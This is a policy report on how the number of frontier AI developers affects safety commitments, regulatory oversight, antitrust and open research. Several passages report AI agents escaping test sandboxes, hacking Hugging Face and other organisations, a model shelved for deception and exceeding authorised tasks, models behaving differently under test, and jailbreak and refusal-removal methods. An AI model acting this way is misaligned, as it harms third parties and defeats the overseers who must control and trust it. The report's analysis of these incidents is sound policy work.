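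Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem", writing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Futurism, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in a post about the change. It said its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong argument from those results that the risk was low. Slower laboratory trials were inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and security standards that no company could meet alone.

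By Anthropic's own account, rivalry is therefore the main explanation, but not the only one. Unclear tests and unattainable security would be problems even for a developer with no competitors. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and reckless rivals pulled ahead, had not yet arisen, so it was responding to competition it expected. A company that wants more freedom has an interest in blaming its rivals. Government mattered mainly because it had not acted. Public pressure explains little, because critics wanted Anthropic to keep the commitment.

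The old commitment was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that already let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and note that it kept all its existing safeguards. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

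OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier adopted similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted such policies. Anthropic also introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, without waiting for its rivals and at what it called a reasonable cost. Companies evidently can still adopt affordable safeguards while competing, but Anthropic gave up the commitment that could have made it fall behind the frontier.

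### OpenAI stops training

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, around the time of Anthropic's change, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Six months later, OpenAI slowed down on its own, at least temporarily.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early August it concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety rules. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models practise tasks) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for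 longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI wrote that the extra security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. That cost rises with use, as a royalty does, while rebuilding the test environments is closer to a fixed cost.

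The second pause came after an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot on the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed this could not happen. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. OpenAI later said that work resumed on 1 October.

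Internal standards are the most direct explanation of both pauses, since OpenAI had found that its controls did not meet them. But the company had other reasons to act:

- **Staff.** Several senior safety staff had left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have gone without a pause, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports.
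- **Public pressure.** The July incident had harmed another company, and OpenAI was expected to sell shares to the public. Another break-in could have frightened investors.
- **Government.** OpenAI faced a voluntary federal review. California law also requires a large developer to follow its own published safety plan, though OpenAI did not mention this in its August announcement.

Four days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI therefore knew that its closest competitor would carry on, but it paused anyway. If only rivalry had mattered, it would not have done so. Competition may still have shortened the pauses or narrowed their scope. Freedman told Axios that how long such efforts last depends partly on "market pressures", and no outsider can tell how long OpenAI would have waited without rivals.

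### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

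Internal standards again best explain the decision, but they overlap with commercial motives. A business doesn't want to give its email and bank accounts to an agent that lies and exceeds its instructions, so shelving the model may have protected OpenAI's sales as well as the public. The sacrifice was also brief, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This is good evidence that a leading lab will give up weeks of sales under competition, but not that it would give up a year of sales.

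### Restraint that depends on rivals

Anthropic loosened its commitments and OpenAI held back its models within eight months of each other, with much the same companies at the frontier, so the number of rivals can't explain the difference. The kind of danger explains it better. OpenAI was dealing with security failures that had already happened and could hurt its own business, while Anthropic was deciding whether to promise expensive precautions against dangers that had not yet appeared.

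The number of rivals could matter more in future, because some of Anthropic's promises depend on them. An appendix to the February policy covers models that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay, if necessary, to match its competitors' safeguards, but only with strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good ones. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still included the appendix.

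Both conditions are easier to meet with fewer rivals. Suppose each competitor has an 80% chance of having good safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is 64% with two competitors and 33% with five. This is the most direct link between the number of developers and a lab's planned conduct in any of these documents. But Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and nobody knows whether it would accept a long delay.

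Anthropic took a similar position in its October filing to sell shares. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what its rivals do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

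## Oversight: what supervisors can do with few or many developers

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to hold back. Outsiders can check such decisions only if they have enough staff, access to the models and some independence from the companies, and the number of developers affects all three.

### The case for fewer developers

With three frontier developers instead of ten, a regulator has fewer companies to understand, fewer sites to secure against theft and fewer models to test. Agreements between developers are also simpler. If every developer insists on inspecting every other, three developers need three sets of mutual inspections, while ten need 45.

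Having fewer developers may save supervisors only a few tests. If the remaining companies take over the chips and engineers of those that left, each may release more models, and three developers releasing 20 models a year each produce as many as ten releasing six each. Supervisors also still need to monitor the followers' models, particularly if anyone can download them.

A regulator that oversees few developers also has fewer companies to compare. When a company says that a safeguard is impossible or too expensive, the regulator can check whether a competitor already uses it. Anthropic said in February that no company could meet some security standards alone. If Anthropic were the only frontier developer, that claim would be much harder to test.

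### Staff and caseload

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers of the three main government bodies. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, impose fines and order a model off the market, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

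The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament described in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) still put the safety unit at about 40, so the new staff may not have started or may have joined other units.

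Britain's AI Security Institute has more staff than the EU AI Office but no legal power to demand access to a model. It had over 150 staff by early 2025, according to Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who wants a larger EU office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the institute began with £100 million, more than double the EU office's €46.5 million, and had hired at least two of the office's staff. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 leading models, all with their developers' cooperation.

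The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also relies on voluntary agreements. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024. Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the center had no leader and was being drawn closer to the White House.

The table compares these resources with the ten developers scored in the section on entry. The American staff figure is only an estimate of how many people $10 million would employ at $250,000 each.

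| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget figure | €46.5m | £100m at the start | Up to $10m (2024) |
| Staff for advanced models | About 40 | Over 150 | At most 40 (estimate) |
| Staff per developer, if there are ten | 4 | 15 | 4 at most |
| Staff per developer, if there are five | 8 | 30 | 8 at most |
| Can it demand a model? | Yes | No | No |

Cutting the number of developers from ten to five would double the EU's staff per developer, but so would hiring 40 more people. At €150,000 each, they would cost €6 million a year, about an hour of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Losing five developers would give up far more for the same ratio. Recruiting the staff would be harder than funding them, because companies can pay engineers far more than a government does.

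The ratios also leave out other work that staff do. Staff in the British institute do research as well as tests, and the EU office must check documents from many smaller developers that are not in the table. If ten companies each released six new models a year, the EU's safety unit would have 60 models to examine and less than one person per model. Each model also takes more work to examine than it used to. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave well only during tests.

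More staff can't make up for missing information or unclear powers. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped write the AI Act in Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Act generally exempts tests that a company runs before releasing a model, as Uuk notes, so it was unclear whether the law covered the break-in. The Commission has since begun investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked three organisations during tests, and the case may settle the question. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case as the law's first enforcement test.

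### Does closer supervision reduce risk?

Banking offers a way to test whether attention from supervisors makes companies safer. Supervisors spend the most time on banks that are already in trouble, so simply comparing banks that get more attention with those that get less would mislead. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem.

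The Federal Reserve divides the United States into 12 districts, each with its own supervisors. Using records of how supervisors spent their time, Hirtle and her colleagues found that the largest banks in a district got extra attention, even after controlling for size, complexity and risk. A bank with $30 billion in assets might be among the largest in one district but rank much lower in New York. The researchers therefore matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts.

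The banks that got more attention from supervisors made safer loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. This is good evidence that supervision works. It also gives some support to the argument for fewer developers, because a regulator that keeps all its staff as companies leave has more time for each remaining company.

The study compares banks that received more supervisory attention with banks that received less, under similar laws. Supervisors could inspect every bank's books and order changes, which the British and American AI bodies have no authority to do. Bank supervisors also know how to recognize a bad loan, while researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is dangerous.

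Supervision can also fail when supervisors are slow to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its staff had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

### Industry influence

Companies may find it easier to influence their regulator when there are fewer of them. Suppose weaker rules would be worth $100 million to an industry and a lobbying campaign to get them would cost $20 million. With ten equal companies, each would gain only $10 million and would not pay for the campaign alone, but with three, each would gain about $33 million and could profit even if it paid the full cost. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about small groups in 1965. Larger groups can share the cost through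 a trade association, but each member is tempted to let the others pay.

For a 2024 study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen said companies influenced policy by shaping which issues politicians discussed. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academics and nine control of information. The experts mainly worried that companies would get weak rules, no rules or rules that favoured some goals too heavily.

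These interviews show what well-informed people suspected in 2024, but they don't measure how much any law changed. They also don't fit well with the theory that leading developers want strict rules to keep out newcomers. If the experts were right, a more concentrated industry would be more likely to get safety laws that are too weak.

Spending has risen quickly since then. OpenAI's reported federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also reported about $3 million in 2025, up from $720,000. Meta reported about $26 million, though that covers its whole business. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in early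 2026.

That split is a reason to want at least two strong developers. When companies disagree in public, legislators hear objections to each company's claims from people who understand the technology. A single developer would face opposition mostly from nonprofits and academics, who have less money and less access to its models. But the split may not last, because companies that disagree about safety laws may still agree about copyright or taxes.

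### Pressure from government

Governments can also put pressure on developers. In its October IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also said it could face enforcement that similar competitors might not. Companies have to disclose such risks to investors, so the warning doesn't prove that officials have singled Anthropic out.

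The company's dispute with the Pentagon is stronger evidence. Anthropic refused to give the military blanket permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found the government's actions retaliatory, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

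By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers and would no longer depend on a single one, according to Fortune (2026). Because other companies sold comparable models, the Pentagon could switch suppliers and act against Anthropic without facing the too-big-to-fail problem described in the section on banks.

But the Pentagon used that freedom against a company that had refused to drop restrictions on how its models were used. A government with many suppliers can choose whichever one sets the fewest limits. Competition therefore makes officials less dependent on any one developer, but it doesn't ensure that they will use their freedom to make AI safer.

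### Evaluators who depend on developers

Much of the expertise in testing frontier models is in small private organisations. METR, a nonprofit that tests what leading models can do on their own, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs them to provide unreleased models, technical details and enough time. A developer that dislikes a report can provide less of these next time. If one company cuts off access, an evaluator that tests ten companies' models loses a tenth of its access, while one that tests three loses a third. Concentration therefore makes evaluators more dependent on each developer, unless the law guarantees them access.

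Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

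The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

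Developers have good reasons to control who shares their secrets, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. Judging whose account is right would require knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI had authorised. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, and an evaluator that hears only approved answers is more likely to miss a problem.

The audit duties in some new laws could make outside evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill, if those laws also give auditors a right to the records they need. The EU has partly done this for its own officials. The Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation, Fortune reports, and it has set up a channel for whistleblowers.

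### When safety agreements meet antitrust law

A small number of developers should find it easier to agree on safety measures, but agreements between competitors can break antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

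Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that most safety cooperation would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but that fear of a lawsuit may be enough to discourage it. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead suggests the companies may have been worried about regulators, but they may equally have wanted to keep their secrets from each other.

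Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), lists forms that cooperation could take, including joint tests, accident reports, shared computing power for safety work and a joint pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. The joint pause has the greatest legal risk because a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output, which the Sherman Act was written in part to stop. A company that pauses alone, as OpenAI did in August, doesn't face this risk because it has made no agreement.

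Felstead proposes several ways to reduce the risk:

- **Change the law on joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying joint projects and limits damages to the actual harm instead of three times that amount. It excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could allow such restrictions when they respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.
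- **Copy the exemption for cybersecurity.** In 2015 Congress let companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. It could do the same for dangerous AI abilities.
- **Restore official guidance.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. New guidelines could include safe harbours (descriptions of conduct the agencies won't challenge) for safety research.
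- **Ask in advance.** Developers could request the Justice Department's opinion on a particular plan.

The two agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026) supported safe harbours for shared safety tests and standards, provided that companies don't use safety as a pretext for a cartel or for shutting out competitors. His safe harbours would not cover agreements solely on output, so a joint pause might still need the change in the law that Felstead suggests.

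The main objection to looser rules is that a safety agreement and a cartel can be hard for outsiders to tell apart. Suppose three developers are each about to spend $2 billion on a new model, mainly to win customers from one another. If all three go ahead, their market shares stay the same and customers get better models. If they agree to wait a year, they put off $6 billion of spending and customers keep paying for the old models. The companies could call this a safety pause even if the new models posed no danger.

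Companies have also used technical cooperation to do less for the public. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting the accusation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could likewise agree to adopt a weak safety standard and not exceed it.

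Joint tests and accident reports carry less of this risk than joint pauses because they don't require anyone to hold back a product. The White House Accord also carries less risk because it doesn't limit speed. But if the signatories formed a cartel through their meetings on safety standards, the president's support would not protect them. The Supreme Court held in a 1940 case about oil companies that approval from officials is no defence unless Congress has authorised the conduct.

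Case-by-case permission also works less well while governments and developers are in open conflict, because a company may hesitate to ask a government it is in dispute with to approve a safety agreement. Anthropic's filing, for example, lists a Federal Trade Commission inquiry among its disputes with the US government. A rule written in advance would give officials less room to reward or punish particular companies. If an independent body also decided when a pause began and ended, developers would have fewer chances to use the pause for their own benefit.

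## Open research: what data rules and concentration do to outside work

Official bodies and invited evaluators do only part of the work of finding flaws in AI models. Academics, nonprofits and independent researchers do much of the rest, usually without a regulator's powers or a developer's help.

| What researchers need | What they can do with it | Rules that affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data they can inspect | Trace what a model learned, check whether it had already seen the test questions, or remove dangerous material and retrain | Copyright, opt-outs, disclosure duties |
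| Model weights | Examine a model's internal workings, alter it, and repeat an experiment years later | Approval before release, liability for misuse, copyright claims over the weights |
| Access to closed models | Test the strongest models for dangerous behaviour | Audit duties, computer crime laws, developers' terms of use |

Concentration leaves these researchers, like the evaluators, dependent on fewer companies for access to the strongest models. An audit law can require a company to give outsiders access to a closed model, but usually to licensed auditors rather than doctoral students.

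### Shrinking access to web data

Much open training data comes from the nonprofit Common Crawl, whose crawler is called CCBot. Website owners can ask a crawler to stay away by naming it in a file called robots.txt, but the crawler can ignore the request.

In 2024, the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, measured robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers across the websites behind three large training collections. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the share of text under these restrictions rose from almost nothing to more than 5% in the year to April 2024. On the most actively maintained sites, the share passed 25%. Terms of service restricted 45% of the text in one collection, C4, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt.

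Three newer counts give very different figures, mainly because they cover different websites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covered the million most visited sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) covered 3.4 million sites in Poland, Hungary, Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, who run a business that measures how visible websites are in AI answers, sampled companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator for *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026).

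| Websites | Date | Share that object to AI training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,668 news outlets | September 2025 | 34.2% block OpenAI's GPTBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 1,000 most visited | Aug–Sept 2025 | 25.2% block GPTBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 1 million most visited | Aug–Sept 2025 | 10.6% block GPTBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 569 start-ups | October 2026 | 3.2% block at least one training crawler | Mehri and colleagues |
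| 3.4 million in five countries | October 2026 | 0.7% (Germany) to 3.8% (Czech Republic) opt out | Lawenda |

Newspapers and popular sites, whose text developers are most likely to want, opt out far more often than ordinary sites. Site owners don't always make this choice themselves. Default settings on website platforms and hosting services produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs that Lawenda found, and between 15% and 20% of those in Poland, Hungary and Germany.

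### Research crawlers

Website owners block research crawlers about as often as commercial ones. Of the million most visited sites, 9.5% block Common Crawl's CCBot, not far below the figure for OpenAI's GPTBot. Among the start-ups, 13 block CCBot and 11 block GPTBot. Companies also train on Common Crawl's copies, so an owner who wants to keep a site out of ChatGPT has a reason to block both. Lawenda's figures probably understate the problem, because the lists of websites came from Common Crawl and missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

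Publishers' blocking of web crawlers may be reducing the news data available to researchers. *Infini-News* (2026) is a searchable archive of 1.3 billion news articles drawn from Common Crawl. Its monthly volume drops from about mid-2023, around the time publishers began to block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. The paper doesn't claim to prove that blocking caused the drop, but it warns that the remaining mix of publishers may be skewed.

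Publishers have also begun to block the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine preserves old web pages, because they fear that AI companies will copy their articles from it. In April, *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* (Lozo, 2026) reported that 241 sites were doing this. In May, Nieman Lab counted 382 news sites, over 50% more than in January, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*. Articles that aren't archived could be lost permanently, since many web pages later disappear. The Internet Archive cites a finding that 38% of web pages from 2013 were gone a decade later.

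A company can often pay for access to sites that would otherwise block its crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others. They attribute this difference to licensing deals. Universities don't have comparable budgets, so researchers can end up with less access than the companies they study, even when a publisher is willing to sell licences to OpenAI's rivals.

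The damage to general training data is less clear. More than 20% of the text that FineWeb-Edu, a popular educational dataset, collected before 2024 came from pages that now block CCBot, but the share of educational text in new web collections has risen slightly. News suffered more, with text from outlets rated highly for factual reporting falling from 0.46% of one dataset's 2020 release to 0.26% of its 2025 release. People who study the news probably lose more from these blocks than people who train general models.

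### Models trained on permitted text

Two projects have tested how well a model performs when it is trained without text whose owners object to that use. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, including court decisions, research papers, old books and computer code. They trained two small models, called Comma, on it.

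Switzerland's Apertus project has a looser rule. Its developers, mainly two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, use public web text unless the owner has opted out. They also apply new opt-outs to copies made earlier. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first models, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the October 2026 versions.

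Neither project gives a simple total cost, but a common rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per parameter per token. For the largest Apertus model, that is 6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion, or about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. This computing would cost about $10 million at the chip price used earlier for the American compute threshold, not counting staff or failed runs.

| | Comma v0.1-2T | Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.5 70B |
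|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion, with much repetition | 19 trillion, including images and sound | 17 trillion, including images and sound |
| Estimated computing cost | $0.1m | $1.3m | $10m |
| Score on MMLU, a broad exam | – | 62.9% | 67.0% |
| A comparable model | Llama 2 7B: about as good | Llama 3.1 8B: 60.7% | K2-V2 70B: 70.5% |
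| A stronger model | Qwen3 8B: better on most tests | Qwen3.5 9B: 76.7% | Qwen3.5 27B: 84.9% |

Comma shows that a developer can train a useful small model without paying for licences or relying on fair use. Kandpal and colleagues also trained identical small models on different datasets. Training on their own dataset gave the best results on science and general knowledge, but training on ordinary web text gave better results on most tests, especially those of everyday reasoning.

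The main obstacle is a shortage of openly licensed text. The longer Comma run repeated some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B on 36 trillion. *The German Commons* (2025) has since added 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, less than 0.5% of Qwen3's total.

Results from Apertus suggest that respecting opt-outs does little harm to model performance for now. Its 8-billion-parameter model slightly outscores Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, which had no such restriction. In 2025 Fan and colleagues, whose work the Apertus project used, found that excluding opted-out sites barely affected small models' general knowledge but hurt their performance in biomedicine, where the exclusions removed major publishers.

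Developers could lose much more data if they had to prove that they had permission. Xu and colleagues had no record of the robots.txt files for most sites in one dataset of web pages with images. They lost about 2% of the data by removing sites known to object, but would have lost 96% if they had kept only sites with a file on record.

The large gap between Apertus and Qwen3.5 doesn't measure the effect of data rules, because the two also differ in training methods and probably in the amount of data. Neither project provides much evidence about the frontier. A $1 billion training run costs a hundred times as much as the largest Apertus model, and the Apertus team halved that model's additional training to free computing power for its next project. Apertus also isn't fully independent of models with undisclosed data, because Xu and colleagues used an Alibaba model to criticise the smaller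 Apertus model's answers in its final stage of training.

### Does legal risk make developers hide their data?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues complain that companies that publish model weights often reveal little about the training data beyond its size. Copyright is an obvious possible reason. Publishing a dataset shows copyright owners which works the developer copied, and it distributes copies that would otherwise have stayed private. Kandpal and colleagues note that copyright complaints led to the takedown of the Pile, an earlier open dataset.

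*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) gives an example from a single researcher, who trained a medical model partly on 1,226 articles with restrictive licences or none and kept it private because the law on releasing such a model was unsettled. The public version learned the task only from articles under permissive licences.

The evidence about large companies is more ambiguous. In its February 2023 report on the first Llama model, Meta named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a data source, and authors cited this when they sued in July. Later that month, Meta said in its Llama 2 report only that the data came from public sources. The lawsuit came too late to explain the change, but Meta may have expected to be sued. OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's data in March 2023, citing competition and safety.

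Legal risk probably explains much of developers' reluctance to publish datasets, but less of their reluctance to describe them. Even if courts settled the fair use question in their favour, developers would still have a commercial reason to keep secret how they built a good dataset.

The EU AI Act requires developers to summarize their training data. Under the Commission's template, they name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by amount of content. Smaller companies list fewer domains. A newspaper can use such a list to see whether a developer copied its site, but a safety researcher checking whether a model was trained on a particular paper on viruses needs the data itself, or at least a complete index.

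The EU's 2019 copyright directive also lets universities, other research organisations and museums copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Copyright owners can't opt out of this exception, though they can opt out of the one that covers commercial data mining. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied Germany's version of the research exception to LAION, a nonprofit that had copied a photograph while building a public image dataset.

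But the exception doesn't oblige a website to let a university's crawler in, and it doesn't let the university republish what it copied, so other researchers may be unable to check a study's data. Most companies, including start-ups that do safety research, can't use the exception.

### How far safety research depends on open weights

Some kinds of safety research need open weights more than others, but there is no reliable count of the studies that need them. Anyone with an account can ask a closed model dangerous questions, but finding out why it answers as it does usually requires the weights.

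In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to some questions unrelated to code. The researchers could run this experiment because OpenAI lets customers pay to train its models further, but only OpenAI could examine GPT-4o's internals to see what had changed. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in an open-weight Qwen model, and other outside researchers later studied the effect's causes in small models whose internals they could examine.

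Research on open models can expose flaws in closed ones. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used open weights to find strings of odd characters that made a model answer harmful requests. Some of these strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, whose weights the researchers did not have.

Closed developers help outside researchers by publishing safety reports, giving them free credits and showing selected testers unreleased models, but the company chooses the testers and can withdraw the model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it was shutting off Codex, a coding model that about 100 research papers had used. It restored access for researchers after they complained. Nobody can withdraw published weights this way, so other researchers can repeat old experiments that used them.

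If Meta and other American companies keep their best models closed, outside researchers will depend more on Chinese developers for strong models to study. These researchers already rely heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

### The case against open weights

A developer can't recall a published model after learning that it is dangerous. In 2023, Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. A year later, Arditi and colleagues compared the internal activity of 13 open models on harmful requests with their activity on harmless ones, and found that one pattern in each model largely controlled whether it refused. The discovery was valuable for understanding refusals, but it also gave misusers a simple way to turn them off.

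Filtering training data may reduce the danger. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material relevant to biological weapons from a training dataset, then trained small models from scratch on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, but they could still use it if a user supplied it in a prompt. The experiment needed training data that researchers could inspect and change, so rules that keep datasets secret would make this kind of safety work harder.

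Filtering out hacking knowledge may not work, since it overlaps with ordinary programming. The argument for keeping weights closed is strongest for the newest models with dangerous abilities. Open models were about four months behind closed ones in May, so outsiders can often study similar behaviour soon after it appears. They may still miss a danger that exists only in the strongest models.

Large companies can also pay for work that outsiders can't afford. If Anthropic spent 1% of its revenue on safety research, that would be $680 million a year at its third-quarter rate, almost 70 times the estimated computing cost of the largest Apertus model. A more concentrated market could give the remaining companies more to spend, but they would also choose the questions and decide which answers to publish. Large companies can still share what they build. In 2024 Google DeepMind released hundreds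 of tools for reading the internal activity of its open Gemma 2 models, which saved other researchers from building their own.

### Remedies

Legal protection for testers is probably the cheapest remedy. In 2024 more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. That October the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for such work, partly because the main obstacles were companies' terms and account bans. A law could require companies to tolerate testing if researchers first report dangerous flaws privately, as software security researchers commonly do. The law could protect researchers from lawsuits without letting them switch off a model's safeguards, which would help limit the risk from criminals posing as researchers.

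A research exemption from copyright would help outside the EU, especially if it let universities share copies with each other for checking. The main risk is that companies would use it to get free data. For example, Stability AI trained its image generator on LAION's dataset. Banning commercial training on the shared copies would reduce that risk but would be hard to enforce.

An exemption won't open a site that blocks every crawler. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* favours signals that let site owners allow some uses and refuse others. Lawenda found that one dominant platform's default can produce most of a country's opt-outs, so persuading a few platforms to use these signals to permit research by default could quickly open thousands of sites. The platforms' customers should be able to change the setting, since many won't know it exists.

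Apertus, which used up to 4,096 chips on a Swiss public supercomputer, is a good example of public computing. Similar machines elsewhere would let researchers train models from scratch on different data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Giving outsiders a frontier model to study would require governments to spend about a hundred times what the largest Apertus run cost.

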